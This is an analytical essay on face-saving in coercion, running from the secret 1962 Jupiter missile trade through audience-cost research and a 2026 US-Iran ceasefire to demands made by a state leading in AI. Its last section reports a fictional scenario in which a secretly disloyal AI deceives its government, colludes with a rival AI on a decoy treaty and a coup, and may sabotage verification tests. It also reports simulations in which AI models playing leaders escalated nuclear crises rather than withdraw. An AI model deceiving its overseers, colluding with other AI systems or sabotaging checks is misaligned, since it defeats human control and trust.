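Kennedy himself probably wrote the Munich line. Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) cites 1964 letters between Alsop and his editor, who referred to Kennedy's handwriting on a draft, and the later recollection of Alsop's son. Nobody can check the draft, because Alsop sent it back to Kennedy and wrote that it had "long since been reduced to ashes".

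After the president's death in 1963, his advisers kept the secret. Sorensen edited *Thirteen Days* and removed what he later called a "very explicit" statement in Robert Kennedy's diary that the Jupiters were part of the deal. Bundy wrote that none of the nine had told anyone, and that they had denied a deal "in every forum".

Evidence of the missile trade became public long before the Americans who had kept it secret admitted it. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told parliament that his government had learned in 1963 of an American deal with the Soviet Union. In 1971 the Harvard scholar Graham Allison concluded from *Thirteen Days*, even in its edited form, that there had been a bargain. Khrushchev stated outright, in a volume of memoirs published in 1974, that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles. In 1980 Bernstein used declassified American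 papers to show that Robert Kennedy had made at least a "hedged promise".

American officials could dismiss a Soviet memoir, but not their own records. The Kennedy Library began releasing transcripts of the ExComm tapes in 1987, and Bundy described the private assurance in a book the following year. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin pressed Sorensen on the subject, and Sorensen admitted editing the diary. Russian archives later released Dobrynin's cables, which removed most of the remaining doubt. By then both Kennedys and Khrushchev were dead, so the secrecy had protected them for as long as disclosure could have hurt them, even though it had not fooled everyone.

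### What the retreat cost Khrushchev

Two days after the broadcast, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, "I am of the opinion that we won." He said he had forced the Americans to promise not to attack Cuba, and that concessions by both sides had led to the victory. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) takes the remark about concessions as an indirect reference to the Jupiter trade.

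The U.S. promise not to invade Cuba was weaker than Khrushchev made it sound. Garthoff notes that the negotiators never agreed on formal wording and relied on the president's public statements. A later memorandum in the records of the U.S. Department of State describes the understanding as "never formally buttoned down". The United States did not invade, but Khrushchev could not have been sure that it wouldn't.

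The Americans also asked for more once Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw. Kennedy's letter had demanded an end to all weapons "capable of offensive use", and his government counted Soviet Il-28 bombers among them, so Mikoyan had to persuade Castro to give those up too. Schelling warns that a demand to pull back leaves open how far, and Khrushchev learned how far only after he had started to comply.

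Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba without consulting Castro, who later spoke of "a great indignation" among Cubans and of the humiliation of being treated as "some type of game token". Criss, in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, writes that the crisis damaged both superpowers' relations with the allies whose territory they had used. The Soviet Union suffered this damage at once and in public, while the United States avoided much of it until the Turks discovered the trade.

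China's leaders were already competing with Moscow to lead the communist world, and they used the retreat against Khrushchev. They accused him of "adventurism" for sending the missiles and "capitulationism" for taking them out. Revealing the deal over the Jupiters might have softened the second charge, but Khrushchev had promised Kennedy to keep the deal secret. If he had revealed it, Chinese leaders might still have said that he had used Cuba as a bargaining chip.

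Khrushchev's colleagues supported the withdrawal at the time but later held it against him. Dmitry Polyansky, a member of the Presidium, prepared a long indictment before they removed Khrushchev in October 1964. In it, he blamed Khrushchev for bringing the world to the edge of nuclear war over Cuba and then accepting humiliating American terms. The plotters appear never to have read it out, and their main complaints concerned the economy, constant reorganisations of the party and Khrushchev's habit of ignoring and insulting them. Historians generally treat Cuba as one grievance among many. Polyansky objected to the gamble as well as the surrender, so even the part of the indictment about Cuba does not isolate the political penalty for backing down.

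### Whether the trade settled the crisis

Lebow and Stein argue that Kennedy's mixture of threats and concessions "succeeded where compellence alone might have failed", because it gave Khrushchev something in return and made the withdrawal less painful. But that would not explain Khrushchev's decision to withdraw if he had made it before he heard about the offer.

There is good evidence that Khrushchev had decided to retreat before he learned of Kennedy's private offer. He had not asked for the Jupiters in his letter of 26 October, when a promise not to invade Cuba seemed to be enough. Notes on the Soviet leadership's meetings by Vladimir Malin, a party official, show Khrushchev telling his colleagues on 25 October that they might have to remove their missiles from Cuba in return for such a promise (translated in Cold War International History Project, 2024). The historians Aleksandr Fursenko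 and Timothy Naftali, who worked in the Soviet archives, concluded that he opened the meeting on 28 October by arguing for a retreat on Kennedy's public terms. Dobrynin's report of the private offer arrived later in the meeting.

Khrushchev's comments also suggest the trade was not decisive. In the 1974 memoirs he called the promise "symbolic", since the Jupiters were already obsolete. When he described the meeting between Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy in the earlier volume, he dwelt on how close the Americans seemed to losing control. The warning that time was running out may have affected him more than the offer did.

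On the other hand, Khrushchev learned of the promise before he sent his acceptance, and he cared enough about it to write to Kennedy the same day to try to get it in writing. He told Kennedy in that letter that his public proposals had taken the promise into account, though he had a motive to say so, because he wanted to bind Kennedy to it. Still, the promise may have discouraged second thoughts or quietened colleagues who wanted to hold out for the Jupiters.

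The trade probably made the retreat easier to accept without causing it. Kennedy could not have known that it was unnecessary when he offered it, and giving up fifteen obsolete missiles was a small sacrifice for better odds of avoiding a nuclear war. The crisis is therefore a weaker precedent than it first appears. It shows that a coercer can keep a concession secret for years, but not that a secret concession can persuade a leader to accept terms he would otherwise refuse.

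### What made the secrecy workable

Kennedy and Khrushchev had several advantages that made this secret unusually easy to keep:

- Few people knew. Kennedy told eight advisers, and Dobrynin said that nobody else in his embassy knew about the conversation. Neither leader needed a vote in a legislature to make the promise.
- The missiles had little military value. American experts had wanted to replace them since 1961, so the modernisation story was true as far as it went.
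- The removal could wait. Because six months separated the promise from the last Jupiter coming down, the two withdrawals did not look like halves of an exchange.
- The Soviet Union could see whether Kennedy kept his word. The promise was secret, but missiles on launch pads are easy to observe.
- Both governments would have lost by talking. Robert Kennedy's instructions were to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it, and Khrushchev had his own reason to keep it from Castro.

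The Americans could no longer threaten to cancel the trade after April 1963, when the missiles were gone. Khrushchev still said nothing in public while he was in power. He may have valued his improving relations with Kennedy, with whom he agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer. He may also have seen little to gain from revealing that he had settled for the removal of obsolete missiles and then helped the Americans hide the deal.

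These advantages depended on one another. If the Jupiters had been important weapons, more people would have asked why the United States was giving them up, and the explanation would have been less convincing. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's outgoing commander, objected to withdrawing them even though they were obsolete. If Khrushchev had needed the missiles gone within days, the Turks would have had no time to negotiate and everyone would have seen the connection with Cuba.

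Delay also meant that Khrushchev had to comply first. He began dismantling his missiles at once, then waited until the following spring for Kennedy to remove the Jupiters. He could accept the risk because if Kennedy had left them in place, it would have been disappointing but would not have threatened Soviet security. A target whose safety depended on the secret half of the bargain would be taking a far bigger risk.

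### The lesson about firmness

The cover-up left most Americans believing that Kennedy had won by refusing to compromise. The *Saturday Evening Post* article quoted Rusk as saying that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and that the Soviets had blinked. The Pentagon's study of the crisis, written without knowledge of the trade, credited an "integrated use of national power" with forcing the Soviet Union to back down.

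Peter Kornbluh, who directs research on Cuba at the National Security Archive, argues in the Portside article that the cover-up kept a generation of scholars, policymakers and presidents from fully understanding how the crisis ended. The false account could also have made later compromises harder, because voters who believed that Kennedy had conceded nothing might have judged his successors more severely for making concessions like his.

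Critics have linked the supposed lesson to the war in Vietnam, where American leaders expected steadily increasing pressure to make North Vietnam give way. Johnson, who sent American combat troops there, was not among the nine men Bundy listed, so he may have believed the public story. But his advisers Bundy, McNamara and Rusk, who helped him escalate the war, had all been in the room when Kennedy made the decision about the Jupiters, so ignorance of the trade cannot explain why they overrated force in Vietnam.

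The public story was also only partly false. Khrushchev retreated under a blockade, while the United States prepared to invade Cuba and demanded an answer within a day. If Fursenko and Naftali are right that he had decided to accept Kennedy's public terms before he heard about the Jupiters, then pressure and the promise not to invade were enough to persuade him. In that case the story misled people more about what Kennedy had been willing to give up than about why Khrushchev withdrew.

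## How leaders in other crises found a way to back down

Kennedy hid his concession over the Jupiter missiles, but most leaders who back down do so where their voters can see it. If audience costs matter as much as Fearon's theory implies, historians should be able to find leaders who suffered for abandoning a threat. Two studies published within a year of each other looked for such leaders and found very few.

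### The search for a punished bluffer

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, surveyed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They then looked closely at the crises that should have best fit audience cost theory, because the threat was clear or because people at the time worried about national honour. They used opinion polls, parliamentary speeches and newspapers to work out what the public held against its leader.

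The best evidence for audience costs would be a public that opposed using force, then turned on its leader for threatening force and not using it. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. They give four reasons why audience costs rarely matter:

- Leaders avoid threats that leave them no way out. They usually keep the timing, the trigger or the punishment vague.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether the leader kept his word.
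- Voters care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments that receive a threat don't think about the other leader's voters in the way the theory assumes.

The Suez crisis of 1956 had the clearest ultimatum. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, and Israel then invaded Egypt under a secret plan with Britain and France. On 30 October Britain and France gave both armies twelve hours to pull back from the canal, and told Egypt to let Anglo-French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. British and French forces bombed Egyptian airfields and landed at the canal's northern end, but stopped on 6 November after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

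During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, abandoned an ultimatum to Egypt and gave in to a threat from the United States within about a week. Yet a few days later 53% of Britons agreed with how he had handled the crisis, and in December 53% thought he had been right to accept the ceasefire. Only 34% had wanted an ultimatum. Eden resigned in January because of his health, although some hawks in his party may have pushed him to go. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election.

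President Carter lost public support during the Iran hostage crisis. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, most Americans at first opposed using force, and Carter's approval rose from 32% to 61% within weeks. By March 1980, 60% thought he should have taken stronger action. He did not threaten military action to free the hostages until April. A rescue mission failed a week later, and his ratings kept falling.

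Snyder and Borghard found many complaints that Carter was weak or incompetent, but none that he had failed to carry out his threat against Iran. Because the public had turned hawkish before he made the threat, they conclude that voters were punishing him for his policy. They also note that pollsters never asked directly about the gap between his words and his actions, so some voters may have minded it without the polls recording it.

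Snyder and Borghard's evidence counts against audience costs more than against capitulation costs, which don't depend on an earlier promise. But Suez shows that a leader can give in to a threat and keep voters' support when most are relieved to avoid a war.

### Trachtenberg's twelve crises

In a 2012 article, Marc Trachtenberg, a historian by training, examined great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. The course notes *Audience costs* list twelve, from a war scare in 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis. Trachtenberg found little sign that rivals considered whether a democratic leader was politically able to back down.

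In 1878 Britain threatened Russia over the terms Russia had imposed on the defeated Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg argues that Prime Minister Benjamin Disraeli was willing to fight if the terms didn't improve, so it hardly mattered whether voters would have let him back down. In 1962 some Soviet officials understood American politics well, but Khrushchev ignored them. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had warned him that putting missiles in Cuba would cause a "political explosion" in the United States.

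In an essay in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), Trachtenberg adds that the theory's predictions are loose. Democracies might avoid wars because rivals believe their threats, or stumble into wars because their leaders refuse to back down in order to gain an advantage, and a theory that can explain both outcomes is hard to prove wrong.

He also argues there that Kennedy did not feel bound by his strong public statements about defending South Vietnam. In the same forum, Bronwyn Lewis argues that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and South Vietnam's collapse. If so, they were using delay to save face. Another contributor, Richard Betts, was only half convinced that either president was ready to accept defeat.

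In some of Trachtenberg's own cases, the public did constrain or punish leaders. In 1898 Britain demanded that a French expedition leave Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, published the diplomatic papers, probably hoping that the facts would calm people. British politicians responded with such heated speeches that he could no longer make even minor concessions.

In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling to strengthen his hand against France over Morocco. Germany then settled for land in central Africa as a side payment, but many Germans still saw the outcome as a humiliation, and Trachtenberg himself says the government paid "a huge political price". Kiderlen had made Morocco a matter of pride, which made it harder to persuade Germans to accept land elsewhere.

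### Whether avoiding a cost shows that it exists

In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) replied that Trachtenberg's argument assumes much of what he disputes. If leaders use vague words or secrecy to avoid committing themselves, they must expect to suffer for breaking a clear public promise. And if clear promises do bind leaders, it would be odd for their rivals to ignore them.

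Kennedy's behaviour in 1962 fits Slantchev's point. On 4 September he had publicly warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. Once he learned that it had, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, pointed out that Kennedy had promised only to act and hadn't said how. He could therefore keep his word with a blockade instead of an invasion.

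Snyder and Borghard reply that the public was already hawkish about Cuba, so Kennedy would have been in trouble for doing nothing even if he had never issued the warning. Robert Kennedy told the president that he would have been impeached. The recordings show that the president feared looking weak, but we can't tell from them how much of the political damage would have come from inaction and how much from breaking a promise.

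Selection effects offer another defence of the theory, since leaders who would suffer badly for a failed bluff rarely try one. Snyder and Borghard answer that the theory requires leaders to run a real risk, so some bluffs should fail and some leaders should visibly suffer. Their objection is fair, but the leaders who take such risks are probably the ones who expect to survive them.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that archives can settle whether leaders deliberately use public anger to tie their own hands. A leader who plans to do this has good reason not to write the plan down, because the public might not cooperate if it found out. He may also act on instinct, without putting the idea into words. The lack of such plans in the records is therefore weak evidence that leaders never had them.

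Scholars also disagree about whether public anger kept Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, from compromising with China over their disputed border. In 1959 Nehru published his government's correspondence with China about the border. Indians were outraged, and Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. The two countries fought a war in 1962. Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru already wanted a hard line and that the public simply thought China was the aggressor. In a longer draft of his reply to Trachtenberg, Slantchev argues that the opposition forced Nehru to publish the correspondence, and that the outcry ruined the chance of a private settlement.

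Keeping the letters secret might have prevented a war if the outcry was what stopped Nehru from compromising. But if he wanted a hard line anyway, he would have refused China's terms in private too.

### A tribunal that could take the blame

A leader who can't hide a concession may be able to let someone else order it. In the Alaska boundary dispute, which Kurizaki uses to illustrate his theory of private threats, the United States and Canada disagreed about who owned the inlets along Alaska's southern coast. In January 1903 the United States and Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign policy, agreed to submit the question to six jurists, three from each side.

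President Theodore Roosevelt's choices included his own secretary of war, so nobody expected the American members to vote against him. Britain named two Canadians and Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England. If the Canadians voted for Canada, Alverstone would decide the outcome.

Meanwhile, Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that if the tribunal deadlocked, he would have the United States draw the line itself. He sent one such message in a letter to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice visiting England, who showed it to a member of the British cabinet. In October Alverstone voted with the Americans, and the United States won most of what it had claimed.

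Roosevelt's private threat gave Britain a reason to concede. Because the dispute went to a tribunal, ministers could say that a senior judge, Alverstone, had interpreted an old treaty, and most of the public didn't know about Roosevelt's messages. But Alverstone insisted that he had followed the law, and the American legal case was strong, so Britain might have lost even without the threat.

The tribunal worked less well in Canada. Its two Canadian members refused to sign the award, and many Canadians believed that Britain had sacrificed their interests to please Washington. They had reason to distrust the tribunal, because the American judges included a serving cabinet member. By making it almost impossible for the tribunal to rule against him, Roosevelt also made its ruling less convincing to Canadians.

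Leaders facing domestic opposition often seem to want political cover for concessions. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), Todd Allee and Paul Huth found that governments in territorial disputes were more likely to choose arbitration or a court over ordinary negotiation when they were more accountable to a political opposition and when the dispute mattered more to the public. This is consistent with leaders using legal rulings to avoid blame, but it doesn't show that voters forgive them.

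A popular vote can also give leaders a way to back down. Snyder and Borghard give the example of the Saar, a German territory that the League of Nations governed after the First World War. Its people voted in 1935 to rejoin Germany, so other governments could say they were following an agreed rule rather than yielding to pressure.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American airmen. Washington knew, yet neither government told its public. In *Facing Off and Saving Face*, Austin Carson (2015) calls this "tacit collusion", meaning that each side kept the other's secret without agreeing to. If the American government had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, it would have faced pressure to retaliate, and Moscow might then have felt obliged to respond.

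Carson borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people protect one another from embarrassment. Someone who ignores a dinner guest's blunder spares the guest from having to apologise and everyone else from reacting. Secrecy likewise gave the two superpowers what Carson, following Goffman, calls a "backstage", where they could break the limits they observed in public without starting a wider war.

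In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to trust the other to keep a promise. Over Korea, the two governments only had to stay silent, and each could see every day that the other was doing so. Each gave up the chance to respond openly but conceded nothing to the other. Governments can easily hide a failure to respond from people who don't know there is anything to respond to.

This works only while both governments want to keep the war limited. A government that wanted to escalate could have published what it knew. American officials may have kept quiet for other reasons, such as protecting intelligence sources, so their silence alone doesn't prove they were managing public pressure.

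### The 2026 ceasefire between the United States and Iran

On 7 April 2026, more than five weeks into the American and Israeli war on Iran, President Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". That evening he announced a two-week ceasefire. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), some European diplomats had feared he meant to use nuclear weapons. State Department officials told one government they didn't know what he meant.

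Britain, France and Germany drafted a harsh joint statement that day but decided not to release it. They thought Trump was blustering, and worried that a public rebuke might make him continue the bombing. Their silence may have made it easier for him to stop, since nobody could say he was giving in to European criticism.

The Reuters account leaves unclear what Iran offered for the ceasefire and whether either government promised anything in private. European officials had already thought a ceasefire was possible, so the timing doesn't prove that the threat worked. Trump also needed a way out of his own threat, so the ceasefire may have saved face for both sides.

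In mid-June, the US and Iran electronically signed a fuller settlement, a 14-point memorandum. Global Times' *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) describes its military and shipping terms. The Week's *‘End of war’* (2026) summarises the nuclear and economic terms, and Ynet's *What’s in the US-Iran deal?* (2026) adds that Iran must at least dilute its enriched uranium.

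| Issue | What the United States promised | What Iran promised |
|---|---|---|
| The war | To end it permanently and not to threaten or use force | The same |
| Shipping | To lift its naval blockade within 30 days | To arrange safe passage for commercial ships, free of charge for 60 days |
| Nuclear programme | No matching promise | Not to seek nuclear weapons, and at least to dilute its enriched uranium on its own territory under international supervision |
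| Money | Oil-export waivers, the release of frozen assets, gradual sanctions relief and help with reconstruction | No matching promise |
| American forces near Iran | To withdraw them within 30 days of a final agreement | No matching promise |

Before the war, American officials had demanded an end to enrichment and sometimes limits on missiles, but The Week's summary mentions no missile limits. An earlier article in The Week, *Strategic success or failure?* (2026), reported that the two sides had left contentious issues for later talks. Iran's opening demands are harder to establish, so it isn't clear how far Iran moved.

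Several parts of the memorandum would help Iranian leaders deny that they had surrendered. The two governments promise to respect each other's sovereignty, which makes the agreement look like one between equals. Iran "reaffirms" that it won't seek nuclear weapons, so it can say this was its policy all along. The text also calls for a United Nations Security Council resolution, which would let Iran say it was complying with an international decision as well as an American demand.

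Both governments claimed victory after the signing and, according to China Daily's *Deal promises end to conflict* (2026), gave conflicting accounts of the terms before the text was published. Two days later, American officials read out the 14 points, as CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) reports, and Iran's state news agency published the text. Each government therefore had time to give its own version before outsiders could check it.

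None of these reports reveals a secret side deal, but they can't rule one out. Newspapers in November 1962 contained no proof of the promise about the Jupiter missiles either. The reports date from June, so they can't show whether the two governments kept their promises or reached the final agreement due by mid-August, a deadline they could extend.

Iran's acceptance doesn't show that better wording would have prevented the war. In February, analysts had emphasised Supreme Leader Khamenei's fear of looking weak, but he was now dead. Both sides had learned how damaging the fighting was, and the United States was now offering sanctions relief and an end to its blockade. Iranian leaders could also say they had fought for more than three months before signing anything. Any of these changes might have mattered more than the careful wording.

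### Matching the device to the concession

| What a government gave up | Device | Who still objected |
|---|---|---|
| An open response to foreign pilots (Korea) | Silence on both sides | Few people, because the public did not know |
| Disputed territory (Alaska, 1903) | A tribunal, with a private threat behind it | Canadians |
| A military operation (Suez, 1956) | Deference to an ally, and a United Nations force to supervise the withdrawal | A minority of hawks |
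| A claim in Morocco (Germany, 1911) | Land elsewhere | German nationalists |
| Control of enriched uranium and shipping (Iran, 2026) | Reciprocal concessions, careful wording and postponement | Not yet clear |

Secrecy works best when a government gives up something the public never expected to see, such as retaliation for an attack the public hasn't heard about. A leader can't hide a loss of territory, so he needs a reason for it that he can state openly. A court ruling or a vote can provide one, but only if people think the result could have gone the other way.

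A trade is better suited to a concession that inspectors or satellites will reveal anyway, because the leader can point to what he got in return. It is less useful if he has told his public that nothing could make up for losing what is at stake, as Kiderlen discovered. Postponing the hardest issues lets both leaders sign something now, but the target state will face the same demand later, perhaps after it has given up its best means of resisting.

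The coercer also gives up something different in each case. If it agrees to an honest tribunal, it may lose the case. If it keeps the other side's concession secret, its leader can't boast about winning. In a trade, it has to hand over something the other side values, and a government that expects to win by force may see no reason to do that.

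## Whether face-saving could make an AI leader's demands acceptable

No state has yet used a lead in AI to make demands of a nuclear-armed rival. The evidence consists of policy proposals, a fictional scenario, simulated crises played by AI models, and comparisons with older disputes. It cannot show how a real government would respond, but it gives some idea of which terms a rival would refuse and why.

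### What a large lead would threaten

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument about how a lead in AI could affect nuclear deterrence. It distinguishes two kinds of advantage that a state might gain from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down its missiles.

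A rival that gives in to a state with subnuclear dominance can still refuse the next demand, but one that gives in to a state with a strategic monopoly may not be able to. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to act before a monopoly exists. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the leading project, starting with spying and hidden cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if those fail. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reject the idea that China would wait for the United States to build superintelligence and then accept its dictates.

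In that standoff, the state that is behind threatens the AI leader. An American president who stopped a national AI project because China had threatened to bomb it would face a capitulation cost of his own. Hidden sabotage would spare him some of it, because training an AI system often goes wrong without any interference and his government could blame a technical fault, much as Washington kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat will deter only if each government knows the other is ready to attack, though this doesn't require either public to know.

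Hendrycks and colleagues also describe terms that rivals might accept. A state could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and both sides could agree not to bury their data centres out of reach of attack. Later, they might share off-switches for dangerous projects. Eventually, they could develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and negotiate how to share the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would work, because they think states would cheat unless they faced verification and a threat of force.

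### Two fictional negotiations

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American company and a Chinese one race to build superintelligence. China seeks a deal in both of the story's endings.

In one ending, China is three months behind the United States in AI. Its leader fears that the United States could soon overthrow his government and that China's own AI may be out of control. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty that would pause AI development. Most Americans favour talks, but the American company's leadership asks the president why he should stop while he is winning, and the race continues. Face-saving would not help here, because China, the target, is already willing to concede, and the United States, the AI leader, would rather win outright.

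In the other ending, China wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a joint research project and an international regulator, and engineers on both sides have worked on ways to enforce an agreement. The talks fail because "neither wants to be seen as giving in" and because neither government trusts the technical checks. This is a forecast with two reasons for the failure, so it leaves open whether saving face alone would have produced a deal.

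The two countries' AI systems eventually settle the matter themselves. The Chinese system, which is secretly disloyal to its makers, makes an offer to the American one. They write a public "decoy" treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want, and make a hidden bargain that lets the American system replace China's government. The American system tells the White House everything, while the Chinese system tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both publics are delighted with the treaty, and the American vice-president rises in the polls. Two years later, a coup that the AI systems planned brings down the Chinese government.

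Keeping the 1962 deal secret protected Kennedy from his own allies and voters. In *AI 2027* the secret is kept from the target's rulers, and the public terms suit them so well that they don't look for anything else. A real government that feared hidden terms might distrust an offer because it was generous and easy to sell at home.

### Simulated leaders who would not back down

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. They could choose anything from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included threats as well as strikes.

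Some of the models' explanations seem to describe a capitulation cost. One wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Time limits also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but in games with one it escalated sharply and won 75%. Schelling thought a compellent threat needs a deadline, but these games suggest that a deadline can also push a cornered player into attacking.

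There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. In some scenarios, the instructions said that backing down could make allies defect or threaten the regime's survival, so the models may simply have been responding to those instructions. Each turn they announced an intention and chose an action, which is very different from negotiating a settlement with a secret clause. Payne also cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The results may be better evidence of the advice a government would get from such models than of what its leader would do.

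### Proposals that would bind both sides

People who propose limits on AI mostly avoid anything resembling an ultimatum. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation used to train any AI system and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep the AI applications they already have.

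In July 2026 the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* published a recommendation called Plan A. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown". According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), each country would move its AI chips into data centres that the other could audit. Governments would first declare their computing power, then pause new training runs, and later resume them under the agreement, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

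Plan A offers China more than a promise not to attack. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese companies would get access to algorithms and time to catch up, but he thinks these are the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, he expects Beijing would see the agreement as containment. A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions. That would matter to a government worried about further demands, since whoever later decides what the agreement requires can make new demands under its terms.

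After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments planned a dialogue on AI risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want it to remain an exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated commitments and no discussion of export controls. Neither president would lose face in such talks, because neither would concede anything. For the same reason, the talks would not produce the limits that an AI leader might demand.

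### Four demands compared

An AI leader might demand that a rival stop a training run, cap its computing power, admit inspectors or give up weapons. These demands differ in how easily the rival could hide its compliance and how easily the AI leader could verify it.

| Demand | Can the rival hide that it complied? | Can the AI leader check? | One act or a lasting condition? | Can it look reciprocal? |
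|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Yes, fairly easily | Only with inside access or good spies | One act, but easy to reverse | Yes, if both pause |
| Cap computing power | Partly, because suppliers and staff would notice | Partly, through chip records, power use and satellites | Lasting | Yes, if both accept the same ceiling |
| Admit inspectors | Hardly | It knows whether they got in, but not what they missed | Lasting | Yes, if inspections go both ways |
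| Give up weapons | Only old or surplus ones | It can watch the rival destroy some, but others may be hidden | One act with lasting effects | On paper, if both make cuts |

A government that gave in to a demand to stop a training run could try to hide the concession. The run takes place inside a building, most citizens will never have heard of it, and the government could say it cancelled the run because the results were disappointing. The AI leader would have trouble confirming from outside that the run had stopped, because the same chips can draw the same power for other work. Even if it did stop, engineers could save their progress and restart it a month later. The demand would therefore achieve little unless it became a lasting ban with some way of checking how the rival uses its chips. A mutual pause would look fair, but it would preserve the AI leader's lead.

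**Capping computing power.** Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips, a type widely used to train AI, draw about 130 megawatts, and that only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to keep a list.

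That advantage may not last. The same source estimates that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If the trend holds, a computation that needs 130 megawatts today will need about 12 on chips five years newer. A state might also generate power off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

Experts disagree about how well satellites would detect undeclared data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can do this easily. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats satellite and infrared images as most useful alongside inspections, and warns that developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller sites. Whistleblowers and chip purchase records could still expose a scattered project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that some methods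 for finding underground sites can't, on their own, tell a data centre from other construction.

An equal ceiling sounds reciprocal and could even favour the rival. If both states accepted a limit of one million chips, an AI leader with five million would have to retire four million, while a rival with 800,000 could add another 200,000. But a ceiling on new training would let the AI leader keep the better systems it had already trained. Each government would have to decide which effect mattered more, and could then emphasise the other to its public.

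**Admitting inspectors.** Inspectors are hard to hide because they have to enter buildings full of people. Their arrival is also a familiar sign of submission, unless the other country admits inspectors too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest instead using an AI program that would examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the rules, so no foreigner would see commercial or military secrets. This would also help a leader save face, since his public would see less.

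They call this idea speculative. It could fail if a government doesn't trust whoever built or ran the technical check meant to reassure it. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats say that China's AI is disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine the system. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They then agree to run tests designed by the American AI, using their own older systems. The tests find nothing wrong, but nobody can tell whether the Chinese AI sabotaged them.

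If the AI leader demanded that a rival give up weapons, the rival could retire a few old missiles and call it modernisation, as the United States did with its Jupiter missiles. But it could not hide the loss of its nuclear deterrent from the officers who operate it. Although the AI leader could watch the rival destroy launchers and warheads, confirming that none remained elsewhere would be much harder.

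Equal cuts may also favour the AI leader. Suppose each side has 100 warheads and the AI leader's defences can stop 90% of an attack, so 10 of the rival's warheads would get through. If both sides cut to 50, only 5 of the rival's would get through, while all 50 of the AI leader's still would. The rival would also have given up some of the weapons that let it refuse demands.

Stopping a training run is therefore the easiest of the four demands to disguise and among the hardest to verify, while the reverse is true of inspections. An AI leader that wants reliable proof will usually have to ask for something more public than the rival would like, unless the two governments can show compliance only to each other, as Washington and Moscow did with the Jupiter missiles.

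### Why a stronger coercer is harder to trust

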